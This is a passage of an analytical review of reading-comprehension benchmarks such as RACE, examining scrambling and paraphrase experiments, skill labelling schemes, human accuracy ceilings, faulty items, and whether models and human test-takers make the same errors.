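Newer models can also recover some meaning from text that resembles Sugawara and colleagues' coded passages. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced content words with invented ones and kept the function words, numerals and grammatical endings. After these replacements, a sentence from an unpublished student essay began "At the ghybe of the swuint, we are haiveed to Wourge Phrear-gwurr". A model translated this as "At the start of the story, we meet a man, Chow", which is close to the original.

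The average result over 150 passages was more modest. GPT-5.1's translations had a similarity of 0.59 to the originals, compared with 0.43 to other passages of the same genre. Only models that reason before answering did the task well. The translations were slightly better for texts the model had certainly seen in training than for unpublished ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

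In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a sports report published that day, which the model could not have seen before. The model correctly identified the sport as American football and the news as a one-year, $12 million deal for a player with 88 receptions for 884 yards. But it named the wrong teams and changed the player's seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth". These results suggest that it would probably have picked the right title from four options but might well have misjudged the writer's attitude to the player.

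Current models might therefore score higher than BERT's 26.1% on coded RACE by inferring the missing words from sentence patterns. The codes are harder than invented words in one way, because they also hide function words, and Lupyan and Yang found that passages with a higher share of function words were easier to translate. A current model that scored well on coded passages would show a strong command of how English texts are built, but its score would not mean that the items can be answered without understanding vocabulary, since the model would have had to supply the vocabulary itself.

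Nobody appears to have published scores for a current model on scrambled or coded RACE passages. BERT's scores show that many of the items can be answered without word order, and that remains true however newer models answer them. But BERT's scores do not show how a model that scores above 90% gets its answers.

### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

If a solver understands a passage, its answers should also stay the same when the passage is reworded without changing its meaning. A solver that depends on particular words should score lower. Rewording avoids the problem of restoration, because the altered text is still ordinary English.

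Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested models on Wikipedia passages altered by people's ordinary edits. The edits lowered the accuracy of both older reading models and large language models. Training on altered passages recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

A follow-up, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, compared edited passages with the versions in the models' training data. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 71.1% when the passage closely resembled the training version and 12.5% when it was very different. People's accuracy did not consistently fall, so the edited passages still contained the answers. The model could score far below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had excluded every question it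 answered correctly without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score zero on the remaining questions. The low score therefore suggests that OLMo 2 mostly repeated its first answers when the passage was very different from the training version. The study tested small open models, and the effect may be weaker in the best current ones.

Stronger models still have some of this sensitivity. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles about which objects are in front of or behind others. Reordering the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewording them without changing their meaning lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. Order can matter more with other material. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input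 almost always lowered accuracy, and that longer inputs made models more vulnerable.

In the puzzle study, adding distracting statements hardly changed GPT-5 Mini's overall accuracy, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. BERT's loss of 17.1 points on fully scrambled RACE passages is also a net figure. If scrambling changed 5% of the answers from wrong to right, it must have changed about 22% from right to wrong, and BERT would have answered only 47% of all items correctly both times. Applying Sugawara and colleagues' rule requires that last percentage, which cannot be calculated from the two accuracy scores alone.

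## Do skill labels show what an item tests?

Scrambling experiments show what an item requires by removing something from the passage, while skill annotation relies on human judgement. Researchers list reading or reasoning skills, and labellers record which of them a reader needs to answer each item. A second person labels some of the same items to check how often the two agree. The researchers then compare a model's accuracy on items with different labels.

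Such a breakdown can show weaknesses that an overall score hides. For example, a model may do well only on items whose answers the passage more or less states. If the labels are right, the breakdown will show much lower accuracy on the other items.

### The five labels in the RACE paper

Lai and colleagues took their categories from earlier studies of other benchmarks and listed them in order of difficulty:

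- Word matching: the question exactly matches a stretch of the passage, and the answer is obvious.
- Paraphrasing: a single sentence of the passage paraphrases or implies the question and contains the answer.
- Single-sentence reasoning: the reader has to infer the answer from one sentence.
- Multi-sentence reasoning: the reader has to combine information from several sentences.
- Ambiguous or insufficient: the passage supports no answer, or more than one.

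The sample had 50 passages from the middle-school exams and 50 from the high-school exams, each with five questions. Two crowd workers answered and labelled each question, which produced 1,000 labels for 500 questions. Workers earned $0.70 per middle-school passage and $1.00 per high-school passage.

| Label | Middle school | High school | Whole of RACE | SQuAD | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 29.4% | 11.3% | 15.8% | 39.8% | 13.0% |
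| Paraphrasing | 14.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 34.3% | 41.0% |
| Single-sentence reasoning | 31.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 8.6% | 19.0% |
| Multi-sentence reasoning | 22.6% | 26.9% | 25.8% | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Ambiguous or insufficient | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 25.0% |

(The figures for the whole of RACE give the high-school labels about three times the weight of the middle-school ones.)

The two reasoning rows add up to 59.2% for RACE, which Lai and colleagues cite as evidence of its difficulty, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD and 21% for CNN. But other researchers labelled SQuAD and CNN. It is hard to tell a paraphrase from an easy inference, so part of the gap could come from differences in how the labellers made that distinction. Lai and colleagues do not report how often their own two workers agreed.

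The crowd workers were most accurate on word matching and least accurate on reasoning. The sliding-window program also did better on word matching than on paraphrasing or reasoning. The Stanford Attentive Reader, one of the two neural networks, did no better on word matching than on reasoning, which Lai and colleagues had not expected. They suggest this happened because the network was trained on more reasoning questions than word-matching ones, and because simple questions often have options such as "green", "red" and "blue", which the network's word representations barely distinguish.

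The result may also mean that categories based on how people find an answer had little to do with how this network found one. It is not strong evidence either way, because only about 100 of the 500 questions were word-matching ones, and the network's accuracy on them could easily have been ten points too high or too low by chance.

The same crowd workers supplied both the labels and the answers, which may explain why the labels appear to track difficulty. A worker who finds a question confusing is likely to get it wrong and also to label it as needing reasoning. Using separate groups to label and answer the questions would have avoided this problem.

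### Ten skills for children's stories

Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa (2017), in *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, borrowed from software engineering the idea of testing each component of a program separately. They defined ten skills and had two annotators label 320 questions from MCTest, the set of children's stories. Each question could be labeled with as many skills as it needed.

They illustrate the scheme with a two-sentence passage in which John's sister is called Sylvia and John was annoyed because his sister ate his cake. The table shows the labels for three versions of a question about the passage, where 1 marks a skill that version needs. Coreference resolution means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing.

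| Question | Answer | Causal relations | Commonsense reasoning | Coreference resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why was John annoyed? | Because his sister ate his cake | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Why was John irritated? | Because his sister ate his cake | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Why was John irritated? | Because Sylvia ate his cake | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Psychologists call a table like this, with a row for each item and a column for each skill, a Q-matrix. Unlike a single label, it can record which skills one item requires and another doesn't. A solver who gets the second version right and the third wrong probably failed to connect Sylvia with John's sister.

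In the MCTest sample, 63.8% of the questions needed coreference resolution, 41.9% needed commonsense reasoning, and 61.3% needed more than one skill. Questions with more labels tended to be harder for the four systems that Sugawara and colleagues tested. One of the two best systems correctly answered 73% of the questions that needed no skill on the list and 52% of those that needed four.

The annotators' agreement was 85.0% on a sample of 32 questions. Sugawara and colleagues do not explain how they counted agreement when a question had several labels. If they counted each of the ten yes-or-no decisions separately, two people assigning labels at random, at the same rates as the annotators, would agree on about 76% of the decisions because most of the skills are rare. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, 85% would then be only 0.37.

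Some skills are also tested by too few questions to measure reliably. Only one question needed analogy, so every system scored either 0% or 100% on that skill. Three questions needed logical reasoning, and the simplest program got all of them right.

That program combines a sliding window with a measure of the distance between matching words. It cannot work out what "she" refers to, yet it answered 52.5% of the coreference questions correctly, slightly above its overall accuracy of 50.9%. If it guessed at random whenever matching failed, it solved more than a third of the coreference questions by word matching alone.

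### Half of a RACE sample by lexical matching

In a 2019 undergraduate thesis, Wenlong Zhao labeled about 300 RACE items by skill and tested BERT-large on them. Each item got one of eight labels, and the printed category counts add up to 299. Half of the items needed only lexical matching. The table gives BERT's results as percentages recalculated from the thesis's figures, with 95% confidence intervals added.

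| Zhao's label | Items | Correct answers by BERT-large | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | 150 | 132 (88%) | 82–92% |
| Relation | 16 | 8 (50%) | 28–72% |
| Commonsense | 35 | 17 (49%) | 33–64% |
| The other five categories together | 98 | about 72 (73%) | 64–81% |

BERT clearly did better on lexical matching than on the relation and commonsense items, since the intervals do not overlap. The results do not show which of those two was harder. With 16 items, the result is consistent with a true accuracy of 30% or 70%.

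Half of the items were labelled lexical matching, so a model with the same accuracy on every category would get 50% of its correct answers from them. BERT got 58% of its correct answers from them (132 of roughly 229). It also answered about 65% of the remaining items correctly, far more than a blind guesser would. Given both results, the 58% doesn't show that most of BERT's score came from matching words.

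BERT-large's 50% on relation and commonsense items may have little to do with reading the passages, since it scored 41.0% on RACE without any passages in the ablation experiments. Confirming this would require its no-passage accuracy on those items, which could be higher or lower than average. Zhao's sample may also be unusual, since BERT scored about 77% on it but 68.8% on RACE's development set in the ablation experiments.

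Zhao's labels for RACE also differ from the crowd workers' labels. Zhao's figure for lexical matching is 50%. That category includes close paraphrases, so the nearest equivalent in the RACE paper is word matching and paraphrasing together, which come to 35%. A sample of 299 items could be off by about six points, which is too little to explain the difference. The labellers must have drawn the boundaries between categories differently, or the samples contained different kinds of items. The boundaries matter especially when categories are exclusive, because the result then depends on which label takes priority when an item qualifies for two.

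### The routes a label leaves out

A model can answer an item correctly without the skill named in the item's label. In the simplest version of the John's cake example, which Zhao reuses, the item has the label "causal relations" because the passage states a cause and the question is about that cause. But the passage contains the words "John was annoyed because", followed by the answer. A program can therefore answer correctly by finding the question's words in the passage and copying what comes next, without any notion of cause.

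The Penny Black story has a similar item. Lai and colleagues divide RACE's reasoning questions into finer types, and they use the story's first question, about the making of the first postage stamp, as an example of "detail reasoning". Its options are "in England", "in America", "by Alice" and "in 1910". A reader has to connect the English village at the start of the story with the stamp at the end. But a solver that only searches the passage for the options will not find America or 1910, so it only has to choose between England and Alice. Their example of "whole-picture reasoning" is the item about the returned letter. That label is easier to defend, since lexical matching leads to the distractor about money.

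Labellers normally record how they would reach the answer. Their labels are evidence about another solver's skills only if other routes seldom lead to the correct answer. In DINA, a common statistical model for Q-matrices, a solver who has every skill in an item's row answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the probability of a slip. A solver who lacks at least one of those skills answers correctly with probability g, which covers guessing and every kind of shortcut, so the condition holds only if g is low.

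Suppose there is an even chance that a model has the skills an item needs, and that s is 0.1. If the model answers correctly, the probability that it has the skills becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + g)

With blind guessing among four options (g = 0.25), a correct answer raises the probability that the test-taker has the skill from 50% to 78%. If g is 0.47, RoBERTa's accuracy on RACE without passages, the probability rises to 66%. If lexical matching solves the item 80% of the time, it rises to only 53%, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of the skill. The labels supply the rows and columns of the Q-matrix but not g, which has to be estimated by experiments such as removing the passage or running a word-matching program.

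Labellers can reduce the problem by looking for the easiest route instead of the most natural one. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, adopted this rule when they labelled RACE's high-school test set, which has 3,498 questions. They adapted a scheme that Irwin Kirsch and Peter Mosenthal had developed for rating questions in reading tests. One of its nine scales rates how closely the passage matches the question and the correct answer:

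| Passage and question | Passage and answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | Same words | 0.5 |
| Same words | Synonyms | 1 |
| Synonyms | Synonyms | 1.5 |
| Simple inference | Simple inference | 3 |
| Same words, synonyms or simple inference | Inference that needs background knowledge or another skill | 4 |
| Inference that needs background knowledge or another skill | The same | 5 |

The simplest version of the John's cake question would score 0.5. The question about the returned letter would probably score 3, because a reader has to work out that "it" in "handed it back" is the letter and then infer Alice's real reason. When a question can be answered in several ways with different scores, Zyrianova and colleagues record the lowest. Their labels therefore aim to describe the least a reader needs to answer correctly, which is the right basis for judging what a correct answer proves.

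The labeller may miss the easiest route to an answer, and the scale covers only routes that use the passage. One person did most of the labelling, with regular discussions among the three researchers, so there is little evidence on whether others would assign the same scores.

For each option, Zyrianova and colleagues also marked its basis, the stretch of passage that makes the option plausible. These annotations resemble the critical spans in OneStopQA, but they cover distractors as well as keys and apply to RACE itself. An experimenter could delete the basis for the key and see whether a model's accuracy falls to its no-passage level, or delete the basis for a distractor and see whether the model stops choosing it. Either test would show more about how the model used the passage than the skill label alone does.

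The bases lay in some parts of the passages more often than others, so a model might gain something by favouring those parts. Raina and colleagues gave a model only part of each passage and concluded that the information needed was spread evenly. Both findings can hold if the positional bias is mild, because accuracy could still rise almost linearly as the model saw more text.

Zyrianova and colleagues found only 200 questions without faults among the 3,424 that were about a passage's content. This figure overstates the problem, because they counted every punctuation mistake as a fault. They rejected 2,160 questions solely because of errors in the passages. For 1,203 of those questions, however, the passage had errors they class as severe, which include grammatical mistakes and missing spaces.

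### Can experts agree, and do the skills separate?

Language testers faced the same questions earlier, because teachers want to know which skills an exam tests before they prepare students for it. *Construct Validation of the Multiple-Choice Items of the English Subtest* (Lin and Chang, 2019) studies Taiwan's college entrance exam in English and describes two earlier attempts to label its reading questions by skill, which covered nearly the same years.

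Chen's 2009 study used a list of eight reading skills and found that 55.4% of the questions tested the interpretation of discourse markers, words such as "however" that connect statements. Lan and Chern's 2010 study used a general list of thinking skills and classified 52.4% of the questions under "understand". The most common single type was "recognizing", at 36.5%. A teacher might therefore emphasize connecting words after reading the first study but not the second. Labellers can choose only from the categories they have, so the choice of categories partly determines what an exam appears to test.

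Trained labellers can agree when there are few categories. Lin and Chang recruited five experienced English teachers, who practised on an old exam, resolved their disagreements and then independently labelled 102 multiple-choice items from 2015 and 2016. All five chose the same label for 87 items. Of the remaining 15, four teachers agreed on nine and three agreed on six. Lin and Chang put the overall agreement at 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

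Lin and Chang then checked whether the labels matched any pattern in the answers of 5,000 students from each year. The teachers had sorted the 32 reading questions into two groups, one for information the passage states and one for information the reader must infer. If these are separate skills, some students should be good at one and poor at the other. Lin and Chang used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed set of unobserved abilities can explain the correlations among the questions.

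Lin and Chang decided beforehand to treat two skills as distinct only if they correlated at 0.71 or less. In 2015, the two supposed skills correlated at 0.92, so they shared about 85% of their variance. In 2016, the software could not properly fit a model with two separate skills, perhaps because the two were almost identical. Lin and Chang concluded that all the multiple-choice sections, including vocabulary and gap-filling, measured one general reading ability.

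A two-skill model fitted the 2015 answers slightly better than a one-skill model, so Lin and Chang's conclusion depends on their limit of 0.71. The exam also had only four inference questions that year, which made a separate skill hard to detect. Still, with a correlation of 0.92, few students would be strong on one kind of question and weak on the other. Lin and Chang cite Grant Henning's point that skills can be distinct in psychological theory without being distinguishable in test results. They also quote Gary Buck, who thought that separate reading skills might be only "useful ways of describing what we do when we comprehend language".

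Skills that are correlated among students may not be correlated among models. Students who read a lot of English get better at both finding stated facts and drawing inferences, which alone would produce a high correlation between the two skills. A model's training may improve one much more than the other. Skill labels may therefore still be useful for models even if students have one general reading ability, and evidence of separate abilities in models would not show that the labels are right for students.

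In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence that different kinds of question are hard for people and for models. They had crowd workers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, including RACE, and labelled 980 of them using a set of seven comprehension types. They called a question hard if people's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points above the average accuracy of eight models, and easy if the gap was 20 points or less.

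Questions about numbers, space and time, and logic were more common among hard questions than among easy ones. This pattern also appeared among questions from writers who had no incentive to fool a model, so it was not limited to writers who earned a bonus for doing so and may have learned that numerical questions worked well. When Sugawara and colleagues measured difficulty by people's accuracy alone, no type was significantly harder than the others.

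The models were versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, so newer models may not have the same weaknesses. The result is still a reason not to rank skills for machines by how hard people find them, as the RACE paper did when it listed its categories in ascending order of difficulty. It does not show that the seven types are separate abilities, even in models. Testing that would require many models' answers to labelled items and an analysis like Lin and Chang's.

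### Language models as labellers

Human labelling is slow, and most of these studies covered fewer than a thousand items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had GPT-4o label 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Instead of using yes-or-no labels, their system, ADeLe, rates each item's demands on 18 scales, including verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, modelling other minds and five areas of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above and has a written rubric and three example items for every level. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

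Five people also labelled a sample of items and discussed their scores to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94 depending on the scale. This good agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics as people do, but the rubrics may still not identify the skills a model uses to answer an item.

The labels can be used to check whether a benchmark tests what its makers say it tests. Zhou and colleagues look for items that cover a wide range of levels on the scale the benchmark is supposed to measure and have low levels on the others. Many benchmarks failed one requirement or the other. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty on that scale. A set of Chinese civil service questions that is supposed to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most other scales.

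Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the items correctly, using only items on which no other demand is higher. This treats an item much as a Q-matrix does, since a model is expected to fail if any one ability falls short of what the item needs. They acknowledge a debt to the linear logistic test model, which psychologists use to explain an item's difficulty by its features. In that model, if q is the amount of each demand in an item and w is the difficulty that one unit of the demand adds, then

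difficulty = Σ q × w

Freedle and Kostin made a similar attempt with the SAT when they predicted difficulty from features of its passages and questions.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from an item's skill labels whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a randomly chosen correctly answered item a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrectly answered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the program averaged 0.84 across 15 models. A language model trained on the full text of the questions did equally well. On benchmarks the program had not seen in training, its score fell to 0.75, which was still better than the alternatives.

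GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. This is probably not because its own difficulties influenced the labels it assigned, since it was also the most predictable under the two prediction methods that did not use those labels.

Accurate predictions are evidence that the labels capture difficulty, but labels can do that without identifying the skills an item tests. A labeller who senses that an item is hard may raise its score on several scales at once, and some of the scales correlate above 0.8. The prediction program also used a score for how guessable each item is. The rubric gives a four-option question an unguessability of 75% unless there are obvious cues, whereas RoBERTa's results without the passages imply an average nearer 53% for RACE. A labeller that sees no cues in the options will therefore overestimate how much the item demands.

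ADeLe's scales also do not solve the problem of alternative routes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that uses the same labels, defines an item's demands as the requirements that a "fully competent solver must satisfy". But a less competent solver may reach the same answer by matching words or ruling out options.

### Looking for abilities inside a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out which abilities a model uses by damaging the model instead of the test. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, temporal reasoning and recall of details from a passage. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every ability, they estimated which of a model's parameters mattered most for answering its questions. They set the top 1% or so of these to zero, leaving alone the parts of the network that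 connect words with one another, and gave the damaged model ten ordinary benchmarks. The impact of the ability on a benchmark is the share of above-chance accuracy that the damage removes:

impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

LogiQA, the closest of the ten benchmarks to RACE, has four-option questions on short passages and is supposed to test logical reasoning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, performance on LogiQA depended most on the parameters for temporal and commonsense reasoning, and only modestly on those for deductive reasoning. Removing the parameters for long-term knowledge raised accuracy by one or two points. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge had led the model to choose plausible but invalid options, although a change that small could be chance.

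This approach has an advantage over every kind of label, because it tests what one model does with an item. It is less clear whether it identifies the right abilities. The Llama model solved 77.3% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. After Kim and colleagues removed the parameters for quantitative reasoning, it still solved 74.2%, an impact of only 4%. Removing the parameters for recalling details from a passage had a slightly larger impact, 5%. Mathematics problems need careful reading, but they almost certainly depend on arithmetic more than these results suggest, so most of the model's quantitative ability probably survived in other parameters.

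Small impacts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much removing the same number of parameters at random lowers accuracy. The profiles depended on the model, too. Kim and colleagues compared Llama with two other models of similar size and found an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical profiles. If a profile described only what a benchmark requires, it should have been nearly the same for all three models.

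The names of the abilities rest on human labels too. Ten experts read a sample of the 20,000 questions with their answers and picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time. They judged how a person would solve each question. If the Llama model answered the deduction questions by matching words between the premises and the options, the parameters that Kim and colleagues call "deductive reasoning" are parameters for matching words.

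## Do people's answers support the scores?

If RACE measures comprehension, careful readers should choose the answer marked correct on almost every item, and roughly the same items should be hard for people and for a model that understands the passages. Testing either prediction requires people's answers. RACE didn't include any from the students who sat the exams, so researchers have collected answers from crowd workers and university students.

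### Faulty items in RACE

An item with no correct option, or with two, can't show whether a solver understood the passage. Lai and colleagues checked a sample of RACE items themselves and counted an item as valid if it was unambiguous and had a correct answer. They judged 94.5% valid and called this figure the ceiling of human performance, though no group of readers had achieved that score. Crowd workers scored 73.3%, but Lai and colleagues could not be sure that all of them had read the long high-school passages carefully. Lai and colleagues also don't report how many people judged each item or whether the judges could see the answer key. Seeing the key matters because someone who knows the intended answer can usually find a reason for it.

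Berzak and colleagues gave the job to people they recruited online. The judges saw the passage, the question and the options, and said whether the question had one correct answer, more than one, or none. They also marked every option they considered correct. Three people judged each of 648 RACE items and 648 OneStopQA items. All three found no unique answer for 18.3% of the RACE items, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA. (The RACE figure gives high-school items their usual weight in the benchmark.)

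Berzak and colleagues scored each item to estimate a ceiling from these judgements. An item that the judges did not unanimously reject scores 1. A rejected item scores 1/n, where n is the average number of options that the judges considered correct. A judge who found no correct option counts as having accepted all four, since a reader in that position can only guess. If two judges accept two options each and the third accepts none, n is (2 + 2 + 4)/3, or about 2.7, and the item scores 0.375. The average over all items is the expected accuracy of readers who guess among the defensible options on rejected items and answer every other item correctly.

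They also tested 12 university students in a laboratory, where people were more likely to concentrate. Each student answered 36 items, half from each benchmark.

| | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | Whole of RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items that all three judges rejected | 8.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Estimated ceiling | 94.7% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Students in the laboratory | 90.7% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 95.3% |
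| RoBERTa Large (2020) | 86.6% | 81.3% | 82.9% | 86.0% |

The students came within a few points of the estimated ceiling on both benchmarks. Berzak and colleagues conclude that people fall short of 100% on RACE mainly because of poor items, not hard ones. The students gave only about 216 answers on each benchmark, so their RACE score could be off by five points in either direction. Even so, the two benchmarks clearly differ. Standard readability formulas rate even OneStopQA's simplest texts as slightly harder than RACE's high-school passages, so harder language can't explain the lower scores on RACE.

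The 18.3% figure could still be too high, because RACE's high-school passages are about three times as long as OneStopQA's paragraphs, and three tired judges could all miss the sentence that settles an answer. The estimated ceiling could also be too high, because an item counts as sound even if two of the three judges rejected it, or if all three agreed on an answer that differs from the exam's key.

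Faulty items can also hide differences between solvers. RoBERTa scored within two points of the students on RACE but more than nine points below them on OneStopQA. Someone who had seen only the RACE scores in 2020 might have concluded that the model read about as well as a university student.

### Scores above the human ceiling

Several models now score above Berzak and colleagues' ceiling. Claude 3 Opus scored 92.9% on the high-school part of RACE in 2024, above their ceiling of 86.4% but below the 94.2% ceiling set by Lai and colleagues. Whether models have exceeded what careful readers can do on RACE therefore depends on whose judgement of the items is right.

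If the stricter judges were right, 22.5% of the high-school items have no unique answer. To score 92.9%, Claude 3 Opus must then have picked the keyed answer on about 68% of these faulty items if it got every sound item right, and on more of them if it missed any. Choosing at random among the options the judges found defensible would match the key on about 40% of the faulty items.

One explanation is that many of those items are not faulty, and the model used something in the passage that three people missed. Another is that it predicts which answer an examiner is likely to want. Most readers of the Penny Black story do this with the item about the returned letter, whose key is not strictly true. A model trained on thousands of exams could do it very well, but this is skill at exams more than comprehension. A third explanation is that the keys were in the model's training data. In the last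 two cases, the points above the ceiling would be construct-irrelevant variance.

A new set of faulty items could separate these explanations, because a model would keep its advantage if it had learned examiners' habits but not if it had memorised RACE's keys. A tester could also ask the model to mark every defensible option, as the human judges did. If it marked two options on an ambiguous item but chose the key when allowed only one, it would be distinguishing what the passage supports from what the examiner wanted.

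### Flaws in how items are written

Some flaws leave an item without a unique answer, and others give the answer away or confuse the reader. Teachers have long used checklists to find them. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, automated a 19-rule checklist from education research, using a language model to judge each rule. Among other things, the rules require that:

- only one option is best. A question about where to get something made of wool that "cannot be worn" breaks this rule by offering both a fabric store and a clothing factory.
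- all the options fit the question grammatically and have a similar form.
- the key does not repeat words from the question.
- the options avoid absolute terms such as "never", unless they are accurate.
- the question is complete in itself, not a sentence for the options to finish.

Education researchers consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. In RACE's sample story about the Penny Black, the first and fifth questions both do. All five questions are unfinished sentences, which breaks one rule. The first also has mismatched options (two places, a person and a year), and one distractor in the fifth says that people "never" send each other letters. Yet a pupil who understands the story can answer both questions without difficulty. A count of broken rules can roughly indicate which items need attention, but it doesn't measure how many fail to test reading.

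BenchMarker also searches the web for copies of each item and looks for shortcuts. It counts an item as having a shortcut if models choose the correct answer from the options alone but can't infer the question from them. This rule suits tests of knowledge, but it would miss many of RACE's guessable items, because a model that infers the question and answers it correctly still hasn't read the passage.

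Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. None of the 12 tests passage reading (the SAT items are mathematics), so the study has no results for RACE or OneStopQA. Benchmarks built from student exams had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowd workers or programs, but more of their items were online. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 83% on the others. Bad writing can therefore lower scores, whereas most of the shortcuts that RACE's critics have focused on raise them.

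Removing the flawed items also changed the models' ranking more than removing the same number at random did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged items on seven of the 19 rules. If it tends to flag items that it has trouble answering, removing them would raise its score more than the other models' scores.

The tool's judgements are also less reliable on the kind of item in RACE. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chance-corrected agreement with people about writing flaws was 0.53 on benchmark items but only 0.33 on exams that teachers had written. An older program tuned on those same exams reached 0.48. Human judges would have to check a sample of the results before anyone relied on an automatic count of RACE's flaws.

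Repairing items automatically is harder than finding their flaws. BenchMarker finds more than one correct answer in 22% of the items in MMLU-Pro, which has machine-written distractors, compared with 10% in MMLU. In one item, the keyed answer was that an atomic number changes by "zero", and the new distractor was that it "does not change".

### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Valid scores require more than sound items. Two solvers can both score 80% but miss entirely different items, which would suggest that they answer in different ways.

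Each distractor in OneStopQA has a fixed relation to the passage, so researchers can compare kinds of error. Berzak and colleagues found that RoBERTa and people made the three kinds of error in the same order of frequency.

| Option chosen | RoBERTa Large | Online readers | Students in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading of the relevant text | 8.9% | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Based on another part of the passage | 3.0% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
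| No support in the passage | 2.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Berzak and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper parallels between human and machine reading. It is weak evidence, though, because the writers designed the distractors to attract readers in this order. Anything that finds the relevant sentence and sometimes misinterprets it will choose the misreading most often, and even a word-matching program would tend to avoid an option with no support in the text. The laboratory column is also based on about ten errors in total. One difference was that people did about two points worse on the original articles than on the simplified versions, while RoBERTa did no worse.

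A stricter way to compare people and models is to check whether the same items, and the same distractors, mislead both. This is possible with the Cambridge exams because the examiners published how many candidates chose each option. Liusie and colleagues compared these figures for 448 items with the probabilities that an ELECTRA model trained on RACE++ assigned to the options. On the average item at B1, the easiest level, 59% of candidates chose the correct answer, while the model gave it a probability of 88%. At higher levels, the model gave the correct answer a much lower probability, but the candidates did no worse, because people take the exam that suits their level.

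A model can be more confident than people and still find the same distractors tempting. Liusie and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's probabilities so that its average confidence and accuracy matched the candidates' at each level. They then measured the remaining difference by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

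Here p is the share of candidates choosing an option and q is the model's probability for it. The result is the share of candidates who would have to change their answers for p and q to match. At B1, this share was still 22% after the adjustment, down from 37%.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) made a similar adjustment for 18 open models and added a baseline. The baseline gives the key the same probability on every item and divides the rest equally among the distractors, so it contains no information about which distractors are tempting. Only a few very large models matched people's choices better than this baseline, and only on the B1 items.

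Säuberli and colleagues also checked whether models were more confident in the correct answer on items that more people got right. The correlations were highest for the B1 items, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Even a correlation of 0.56 explains less than a third of the variation. They ran the same test on 549 items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren. Models resembled people more on reading than on history or economics, which may mean that their reading is more humanlike than their recall of facts. But the history and economics items more often included pictures, which the models received only as descriptions. On both sets of exams, the models resembled one another much more closely than they resembled people.

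Chen and colleagues studied item discrimination, which testers care about more than difficulty. An item's discrimination is the correlation between getting that item right and scoring well on the whole test. An item that strong candidates miss as often as weak ones has a discrimination near zero, and examiners usually rewrite or drop it. Chen and colleagues treated 42 models, each with four different prompts, as candidates and calculated the discrimination of each Cambridge item. Within each exam level, these values correlated at only 0.23 with those from real candidates.

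Distractors that attracted many models also tended to attract many people, with a correlation of 0.32. But whether a distractor attracted mainly weak or strong models was almost unrelated to whether it attracted mainly weak or strong people (0.09). Telling the models to answer like weak or strong candidates did not help, since their accuracy under the two prompts differed by an average of 0.56 percentage points.

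Low correlations like these do not prove that models fail to understand the passages. Cambridge candidates often go wrong because they don't know enough English, and a native speaker would not make the same mistakes either. Discrimination also depends on who takes the test, and a group running from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.5 covers a far wider range of ability than the candidates at one exam level. The strongest models make too few errors to compare much, but that can't be the whole explanation, because weaker models should then resemble people more. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that small models matched students' choices of distractor about as well as large ones, despite making more mistakes.

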